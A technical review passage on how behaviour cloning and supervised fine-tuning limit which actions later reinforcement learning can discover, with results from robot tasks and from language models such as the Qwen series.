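Sun and colleagues set aside some demonstrations and sample many actions from each checkpoint at every held-out observation. They then measure how far each action is from the operator's. The errors of the closest samples show whether the policy can still produce something like the operator's action, and the errors of the farthest samples show how often it does something else. As training continues, the closest samples start to get worse while the farthest ones still improve. They score each checkpoint on both halves of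 the error distribution, from 0 for the best checkpoint to 1 for the worst, and choose the checkpoint whose higher score is lowest.

In one simulated threading task, this method picked the same checkpoint as a full set of simulator tests. On a real robot that pushed a T-shaped block, it picked epoch 46 of 200. That checkpoint beat the final one by 10 percentage points in single-attempt success and by 20 in success on at least one of five attempts. The test used only 20 starting positions, so the second difference amounts to four positions. The method also requires holding out some demonstrations from training. The researchers held out 60 of 740, which is not an option for someone with only ten demonstrations.

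Their other remedy, JointAug, lets training continue without narrowing the actions the policy tries. It trains a generative model to produce new pairs of observations and actions, sampled from around the stage of training when that model begins to copy its data. Half of the policy's training then uses these pairs. On five simulated tasks, JointAug achieved a higher success@10 than PostBC or ordinary cloning, and its single-attempt success matched or exceeded that of ordinary cloning. Its final checkpoint was also a much better starting point for RL than the final checkpoint from ordinary cloning, and often as good as the best early one. Generating the observation and action together keeps them compatible, but there is no clear reason to expect a generator trained without tilted grasps to produce one.

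### Adding corrections during RL

RL can also try actions the cloned policy wouldn't take by training a *residual* policy, which learns a correction to each of the clone's actions while the clone stays frozen. *Res-HIL* (2026) traces the idea to Johannink, Silver and others, who corrected hand-designed controllers before researchers applied the method to clones. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025), which introduced ResFiT, used such corrections to train a humanoid robot with two five-fingered hands in the real world.

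Sun and Song call their version DICE-RL. The executed action is

$$a=\pi_{\mathrm{pre}}(s,z)+f_\theta(s,z),$$

where $z$ is the frozen policy's random starting vector and $f_\theta$ is the learned correction. Training maximises the estimated value of $a$ minus a penalty proportional to $\|f_\theta(s,z)\|^2$. It drops the penalty only if the Q-function rates the corrected action at least as highly as the original and the rating is not above the returns that the robot has actually achieved. Without the second condition, the correction could chase the Q-function's mistakes. While practising, the robot also draws several starting vectors and executes the corrected action with the highest value.

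In the three-action task, a correction could turn a level grasp into a tilted one, which steering could never do, but training would still have to discover the tilted grasp. Small corrections over many steps can add up to a large change. As with DPPO, though, training has no successes to learn from if every grasp in between fails. DICE-RL's correction adds no random noise of its own, so it depends on the Q-function to correctly predict the value of actions just outside the clone's behaviour.

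With 50 demonstrations of a difficult simulated tool-hanging task, DICE-RL raised a clone's success rate from 45% to over 90% in about 2,000 episodes. At one minute per episode, this would take a real robot about 33 hours. DICE-RL also worked on three real assembly tasks, but a person had to supervise every attempt, stop clear failures, score the result and reset the scene. ResFiT matched DICE-RL fairly well on the two easier simulated tasks but collapsed on the two longer ones. Sun and Song suspect this was because it explored without a strong penalty.

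Their study of starting policies qualifies the case for breadth. They measured how often a clone's actions had a high estimated value and how varied its bad actions were. Checkpoints from the middle of training finetuned best because they still produced many good actions, while their bad actions had become less varied. On a two-armed transport task, a clone of several operators with mixed skill performed better than a clone of skilled operators before RL but worse after it. The mixed-skill clone produced more good actions, but its failures were more varied and therefore harder to fix with a small correction.

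RL can narrow a policy again as it learns. *DF-ExpEnse* (2026) proposes adding fresh samples from the original clone to the candidate actions throughout finetuning, so a strategy remains available even after the trained policy stops using it. Res-HIL instead has a person intervene where the base policy fails and show the correction, which avoids a long search but takes the person's time.

### Rewarding randomness and reusing demonstrations

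An *entropy bonus* pays the policy for keeping its choices spread out. For a single decision with known values, the policy that maximises value plus $\alpha$ times entropy is

$$\pi(a\mid s)\ \propto\ e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

This bonus can be safer than constant noise. In the cup task, if tipping the cup loses a reward of 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, the policy tips it about once in 22,000 steps. But this low rate requires an accurate Q-function. Before the Q-function has learned anything, both actions have the same estimated value, so the policy tips the cup half the time. The bonus also favours every rarely tried action, whether or not it is useful.

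EXPO, the algorithm Dong and colleagues used in their experiments, limits this risk by applying the bonus only to a small correction of the clone's action. In Sun and Song's comparison, EXPO collapsed on the same two long tasks as ResFiT. Because EXPO caps the size of its corrections, the lack of a penalty for using them seems more likely to have caused the collapse than unlimited exploration.

Stored demonstrations can also help when RL trains on them directly. RLPD (Ball and others, 2023) takes half of each training batch from demonstrations and half from the robot's own practice. The Q-function is then trained on successes even if the robot has never had one, so RL can move the policy towards a recorded action that a clone would have dropped. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) likewise recommends using demonstrations to shorten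 RL's inefficient early search.

This works only if the demonstrations include rewards, and they contain no information about actions that nobody recorded. RLPD relies on random noise to try those actions. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the noise was enough for the short Libero task, but RLPD had limited success on the maze and cube tasks and made almost no progress on the longer Libero task. Demonstrations also matter less when RL starts from a good clone. Removing them from DICE-RL's practice stage noticeably lowered final success on tool hanging but made little difference on the transport task.

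The methods differ in what a developer has to redo:

| Method | What it changes | Does the base policy need retraining? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMRL | The policy's inputs, with RL setting the noise | Yes | Five simulated and three real tasks, all outside the demonstrations |
| IPE | The number of policies that collect early experience | No, but it needs extra policies | Six simulated tasks |
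| Disturbed demonstrations | The recordings | Yes | 20 simulated and five real tasks, one training run per policy |
| Earlier checkpoint | The length of training | No, if the developer saved checkpoints | Two simulators and one real task |
| JointAug | The recordings, by adding invented ones | Yes | Five simulated tasks, plus a simpler variant in a second simulator |
| DICE-RL | The action, by adding a learned correction | No | Two simulated benchmarks and three real tasks |
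| Entropy bonus | The goal of RL | No | EXPO was competitive on two short simulated tasks and collapsed on two long ones, with no separate test of the bonus |
| RLPD | The data that RL learns from | It needs no cloned policy | Solved one of four simulated tasks in the TMRL comparison |

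## Does the same limit hold for language models?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to text. The state is the prompt $x$ plus whatever part of the answer the model has already written. The action is the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. The demonstrator is whoever wrote the example answers, often another model. The probability of an answer $y$ with $H$ tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so for each example, training raises

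$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}).$$

The three-action proof also applies to language models. If a model never writes a certain kind of answer, its own samples can't show whether that answer would earn a reward. But a language model is usually in a better position than a robot policy cloned from ten demonstrations. It has learned from an enormous amount of text before SFT begins, so it can continue most prompts in several plausible ways. Trial and error is also easier, because nobody has to reset a table after a wrong answer, and a program can often check answers in mathematics or code.

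Long answers make coverage harder. If a model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% below the source's, the complete answer becomes about 23,000 times less likely. The loss is smaller than this when many different texts lead to the same result. Chen and colleagues point out that if nobody grades the reasoning, a model only has to cover the final answers.

The reward usually applies to the whole answer. Several of the studies below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which draws a group of answers to one prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer in the group fails, none is above average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

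### What maximum likelihood guarantees

Developers usually judge a language model by its cross-entropy, the average loss on fresh text. This equals the KL divergence from the source plus a constant that the model can't change. A low KL divergence does guarantee some coverage. Chen and colleagues show that the coverage profile, the probability that a source answer is at least $N$ times less likely under the model, satisfies

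$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\log(N/e)}.$$

But the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10, and the formula then guarantees a profile below 10% only for $N$ above $10^{43}$, which is more samples than anyone can draw. The growth with length is more than a weakness of the formula, since even for a model with a single adjustable parameter, the divergence after $n$ examples is, for some sources, at least $H/(4n)$ with probability 25% or more.

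The paper's main theorem avoids this dependence by bounding the coverage profile directly. Let $\Pi$ be the set of models that training can choose from, and let $\mathcal{N}_\infty(\Pi,\alpha)$ measure its richness. This is the number of representative models needed so that every model in $\Pi$ has a representative whose log-probabilities differ from its own by at most $\alpha$ on every answer. For $N \ge 8$, the maximum-likelihood model satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

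$$\mathrm{Cov}_N \ \lesssim\ \frac{1}{\log N}\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\frac{\log \mathcal{N}_\infty(\Pi,\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\right\} \;+\; \frac{\log \mathcal{N}_\infty(\Pi,\,c\log N)+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The part in braces resembles the usual bounds on how well a model learns a distribution, but without an explicit penalty for length. Dividing it by $\log N$ means that someone who can afford 1,000 samples instead of 10 gets a bound three times smaller on that part. The last term is the missing mass. It treats models as different only if they disagree enormously about some answer, but it doesn't get the same division by $\log N$. Chen and colleagues prove that neither term can be removed in general.

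The proof uses the fact that bad coverage lowers a model's likelihood on the training data. Suppose a model makes 5% of the source's answers at least $N$ times less likely than the source does. With enough examples, a similar share of the training answers will be among them, and each one lowers the model's log-likelihood by at least $\log N$ relative to the source's. The model could offset this only by fitting the remaining answers better than the source does, and the part in braces limits how much it can gain that way. Maximum likelihood would therefore have picked another model. The argument doesn't cover answers missing from the training data, so the missing-mass term remains.

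To test the effect of path length, the researchers trained small models to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. At each length, 94% of the graphs were easy and the rest were too hard to learn from the available examples. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the path length, but the coverage profile hardly changed.

The theorem explains why ordinary pretraining can give a model broad coverage without aiming for it. Its guarantee is weaker for SFT on a few hundred specialised examples, where $n$ is small. The theorem also assumes that some model in $\Pi$ matches the source exactly, that training finds the maximum-likelihood model, and that the prompts come from the same distribution throughout.

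### A better fit with worse coverage

When the model can't match the source, coverage can peak midway through training, as it did in one graph experiment. Each graph had eight layers of four nodes between start and finish, and two of those layers each had two usable nodes, which made four valid paths. One rule picked the right path on 90% of graphs and another rule picked it on the other 10%, and the model couldn't tell which rule applied.

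A simplified calculation shows why the loss and the coverage disagree. Compare a model that divides its probability evenly between the two rules with one that matches their frequencies:

| | Even split | Matched frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of following the common rule | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| KL divergence | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Coverage profile at $N = 5$ | 0 | 0.1 |
| Success in one attempt | 50% | 82% |
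| Success in at least one of eight | 99.6% | 95.7% |

Matching the frequencies halves the KL divergence and makes a single attempt far more reliable. But on the rarer graphs the right path is ten times less likely than under the source, so eight attempts often miss it. In the real experiment, the KL divergence kept falling through 50,000 fine-tuning steps, while coverage worsened during the second half. Coverage and KL divergence predicted success about equally well for few attempts, but coverage predicted it better for many. According to the researchers, the model failed to fit both rules because of limits on what it can represent and because the number of examples was finite.

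Since nobody can calculate the coverage profile without knowing the source's probabilities, Chen and colleagues propose choosing a checkpoint by tournament. Each checkpoint $\pi$ competes against every other checkpoint $\pi'$ on $n$ held-out examples, and the winner is

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\pi'}\ \frac{1}{n}\,\#\big\{i : N\,\pi(y_i \mid x_i) \le \pi'(y_i \mid x_i)\big\}.$$

A checkpoint scores badly if another checkpoint assigns many of the held-out answers at least $N$ times the probability that it does. With $N = 3$, the frequency-matching model in the table would lose to the even model on 10% of examples, because 0.5 is five times 0.1. The even model would lose on none, because 0.9 is only 1.8 times 0.5. On the graph task, the tournament picked checkpoints with higher success over repeated attempts than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence.

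The method needs only the probabilities that each checkpoint assigns to known answers, so it takes little compute. But it can't detect a loss that all the checkpoints share, or one that involves answers missing from the held-out set.

### Changing a behaviour's starting probability

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tests the link between coverage and RL by varying the coverage. The task was to produce a particular film quotation about a box of chocolates. The researchers prepared three versions of each model: one unchanged, one trained to give the quotation more often, and one trained to avoid it. They then trained all three with RL, rewarding the exact line. The table gives the share of 10,000 samples that contained it.

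| Model | Unchanged, before RL | Unchanged, after RL | Encouraged, before RL | Encouraged, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |

Every model trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero. The unchanged models' results are consistent with rarer actions being harder to learn. Qwen2-7B needs about 84 samples for a 95% chance of producing the line once, and it learned the line after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen2-1.5B needs about 965 samples and barely improved. The largest model did worst, so size didn't guarantee coverage of this answer. It never produced the line in 10,000 samples, but its true rate might be slightly above zero, since a rate of 0.03% would give the same result about 5% of the time.

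There is no fixed threshold, however. The model mentioned earlier that stalled near 10% was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with RL on a competition mathematics problem. It began at 3.9%, slightly above Qwen2-7B's rate for the quotation. The version that had first learned the derivation began at 26.6% and improved far more. A long solution is probably harder to reinforce than a fixed sentence, because successful attempts can differ in most of their tokens.

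Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, studied a gap in the SFT examples that would matter more in practice than a missing film quotation. They built simulated medical cases in which a model asks about symptoms and findings, one at a time, and then chooses an action. The reward is the value of that action minus 0.03 per question. For a set of chest and abdominal cases, they removed most of the high-risk patients from the SFT examples and then tested the model on 200 new cases, 14 of them high-risk.

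The biased policy earned +0.337 on average over all cases but −0.285 on the high-risk ones. The model never chose emergency treatment when the SFT data contained no high-risk examples, but chose it in 21% of sampled dialogues when 30% of those examples remained. In the second case RL could have reinforced the action, but it did not reliably repair the weakness.

So being able to sample an action is not enough. The 21% doesn't measure whether the model chose emergency treatment for the right patients, and demonstrator action coverage requires the action in each state where the demonstrator would take it. A rare group also has little influence on the average reward. Murphy and Saenz saw this effect when they trained a model to decide on repeat prescriptions. After careful SFT, outcome-only RL raised the average value from +0.318 to +0.431 and cut the number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3. On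 the seven high-risk cases, the value fell from +0.195 to +0.032. That result comes from one training run, but it illustrates how RL can remove useful behaviour learned in SFT.

### When the better SFT checkpoint gains less

Developers normally compare SFT methods by how well the model performs right after fine-tuning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, put 19 fine-tuned models through the same RL procedure on logic puzzles, and the models' ranking changed considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B, the best method before RL trained only on tokens to which the model already assigned a high probability. That method ranked last after RL, behind ordinary SFT. Success over many attempts before RL didn't reliably predict the final ranking either.

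A comparison in Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026), in *PriFT*, shows a similar reversal with a known difference between the methods. A method called DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the probability that the model currently gives it. PriFT uses the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before SFT. One version, PriFT-prob, multiplies the loss by that probability, and another, PriFT-mass, uses it to decide which tokens to train on at all. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks:

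| | Success@1 before RL | Success@1 after RL | Success@16 before RL | Success@16 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 42.7% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 67.6% |

DFT began 13 points ahead of ordinary SFT on single attempts and ended 3 points behind. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which tokens that are already likely get more weight, which makes them even more likely.

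The corn task shows how far that loop can go. Suppose the demonstrations continue the same text with token A seven times and token B three times, and the model gives them probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ that sum to one. Under DFT, the average push on A's score is

$$0.7\,p_A(1-p_A) - 0.3\,p_B\,p_A = 0.4\,p_A\,p_B.$$

This is positive as long as B has any probability, so training continues until B has vanished, even though B makes up 30% of the data. Ordinary SFT would settle at 70% A and 30% B. PriFT-prob settles where each token's probability is proportional to its share of the data times its probability in the frozen model. If the frozen model favoured A by nine to one, PriFT-prob would settle at about 95% A and 5% B. It therefore also reduces coverage of the demonstrator's actions, but it doesn't eliminate an alternative that appears in the data.

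The comparison doesn't prove that lost coverage limited DFT's improvement during RL. Before RL, DFT's success@16 was slightly higher than ordinary SFT's, so that measure showed no loss of coverage relative to SFT. Some of SFT's improvement during RL may also have been recovery, since SFT had lowered the original model's success@16 from 66.4% to 55.0%. Still, a model that is nearly certain of every token tends to produce similar answers, so a method that compares answers within a group has little to learn from.

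Zhang and colleagues propose a different weighting, called PEAR, that looks ahead. For token $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens, the weight is

$$G_t = \lambda^{T-t} \prod_{j=t+1}^{T} \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{1:j-1})}{\pi^\beta(y_j \mid x, y_{1:j-1})},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi^\beta$ is the model that wrote the examples, and $\lambda = 0.999$. A token gets little weight if the rest of the recorded answer is something the trained model would hardly ever write. The reasoning is that RL will seldom revisit such a path. To keep the products stable, the researchers limit how far a single token can change the weight. Each later token can cut it by at most about 8%, but over 50 tokens this adds up to a cut of 98%.

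After the same RL, PEAR beat ordinary SFT on average across the mathematics benchmarks for all four models in the main comparison. PEAR raised Success@8 from 56% to 65% for Qwen3-4B and from 59% to 64% for Qwen3-8B. The largest improvement, from 32% to 65%, was on a model that performed very poorly after ordinary SFT. Before RL, PEAR did not always beat ordinary SFT, so a developer who compared only the SFT checkpoints could have rejected it.

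PEAR complicates the argument for covering everything the demonstrator does. It gives less weight in training to parts of the demonstrations that don't suit the model, but the model later finds more correct answers, even over 64 attempts. A pretrained language model already has its own ways of solving many problems, so it can do without some of the demonstrator's, unlike a robot that learned everything from ten recordings.

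Wagenmaker and colleagues left open whether posterior behavioural cloning (PostBC) would help language models. Their table formula would not carry over directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one imaginary recording of each would make the model choose at random 99.99% of the time after ten visits to the same text. The model from before SFT, $\pi_{\mathrm{pt}}$, could supply a more sensible prior. Spreading $k$ imaginary recordings across the vocabulary in proportion to its probabilities would give

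$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{T(s,a) + k\,\pi_{\mathrm{pt}}(a \mid s)}{T(s) + k}.$$

A token that is missing from the SFT data but has a reasonable probability under the pretrained model would then keep some probability. PriFT-prob can't do this, because it multiplies by the token's share of the data, which is zero. The formula still counts visits to identical text, and long texts rarely repeat, so a practical version would need a way to recognise similar contexts.

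### Does RL only amplify what the model can already do?

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues that compared language models before and after RL while varying the number of attempts. The RL-trained models were much better on a single attempt, but given enough attempts, the original models often solved the same problems. This suggests that RL mostly makes solutions the model could already produce more likely. Qu also cites Zhao and others, who controlled the pretraining data and found that RL concentrated on patterns the model had learned from it.

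Experiments with random rewards support the same conclusion. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* reproduces a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve at mathematics when RL rewards its answers at random. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement must come from strengthening what the model already tended to do. Training another model, OLMo 3, with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts reduced its score on a school mathematics test from 86% to about 32%.

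However, allowing many attempts can make the original model look more capable than it is. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing finds it within 1,000 attempts 63% of the time. Qu therefore recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successes, as Yue and colleagues did.

One reply is that RL looks limited because researchers usually reward only the final answer. On the competition problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved in 3.9% of samples, *Demystifying* also gave partial credit for each of five steps, as judged by another language model. Success rose to 92.2%, compared with 10.2% when only the final answer counted. The trained model combined partial steps into solutions unlike the one used for SFT.

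They present this as evidence that RL can teach behaviour the starting model almost never produces. But a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 64 attempts, so by Yue and colleagues' standard it could already solve it. The version trained to avoid the correct answer is a harder test. With partial credit, its average reward climbed to about 0.6, but none of its 128 test samples reached the right answer. Partial credit speeds up learning and can rebuild some of the steps, but it required the researchers to know the solution in advance.

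Another reply is that RL can teach models to combine skills. Qu describes an experiment by Yuan and others in which models learned two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately. They then learned through RL to compute $f(g(x))$, which they had never seen, and the skill transferred to new settings. Bansal and others, also cited by Qu, applied RL directly to models partway through pretraining and improved their success rate over both few and many attempts.

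Qu argues that these findings describe models in different starting conditions. If a model already produces complete solutions sometimes, RL can amplify them. If it has mastered the parts but rarely combines them, the difficulty is composition. If it lacks some of the parts, it needs more training before RL can help much.

To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then 12134. Each problem required two to four operations, and only a completely correct solution earned a reward. The table shows results for models that had learned both operations almost perfectly and were then trained on 0, 100 or 300 worked examples of combining them. Qu measured success on 150 new problems, with 64 attempts at each, and averaged the results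 after RL over three runs.

| Model | Worked combinations | Success@1, before → after RL | Success@64, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| | 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 18.0% → 48.2% |
| | 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 89.3% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 50.0% |
| | 100 | 54.8% → 97.9% | 63.3% → 99.1% |
| | 300 | 96.0% → 98.9% | 98.7% → 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
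| | 100 | 4.6% → 31.1% | 7.3% → 32.2% |
| | 300 | 19.2% → 86.8% | 53.3% → 97.1% |

Knowing both operations was not enough for the two Qwen models. After 100 worked combinations, they occasionally solved a whole problem, and RL improved them substantially. Gemma went from no successes to almost half without any worked combinations. However, Qu looked through its samples on the training problems and found that before RL it had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each, so RL had a few successes in 128,000 attempts to build on.

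Testing each operation separately was a poor guide to whether models could use it in complete solutions. Models trained on only the first operation and 300 worked examples combining both failed almost every test of the second operation alone, but they used it in complete solutions. RL raised their single-attempt success from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't yet show that testing operations separately adds anything to testing complete solutions.

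Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "new". A language model's softmax gives every possible text some probability, so in the strictest sense RL never produces an answer the model could not already have given. In practice, training fails to find successes that are too rare, and the threshold depends on the number of samples, the reward and the variety of problems.

Qu's results also show that a model doesn't need coverage on every problem. With 100 worked combinations, Qwen3-1.7B could solve 27 of the 150 test problems within 64 attempts each before RL, and about 72 afterwards. It had practised on other problems, so what it learned from solving those must have carried over. This can't happen in the three-action proof because there is only one decision, and the clone never succeeds at it.
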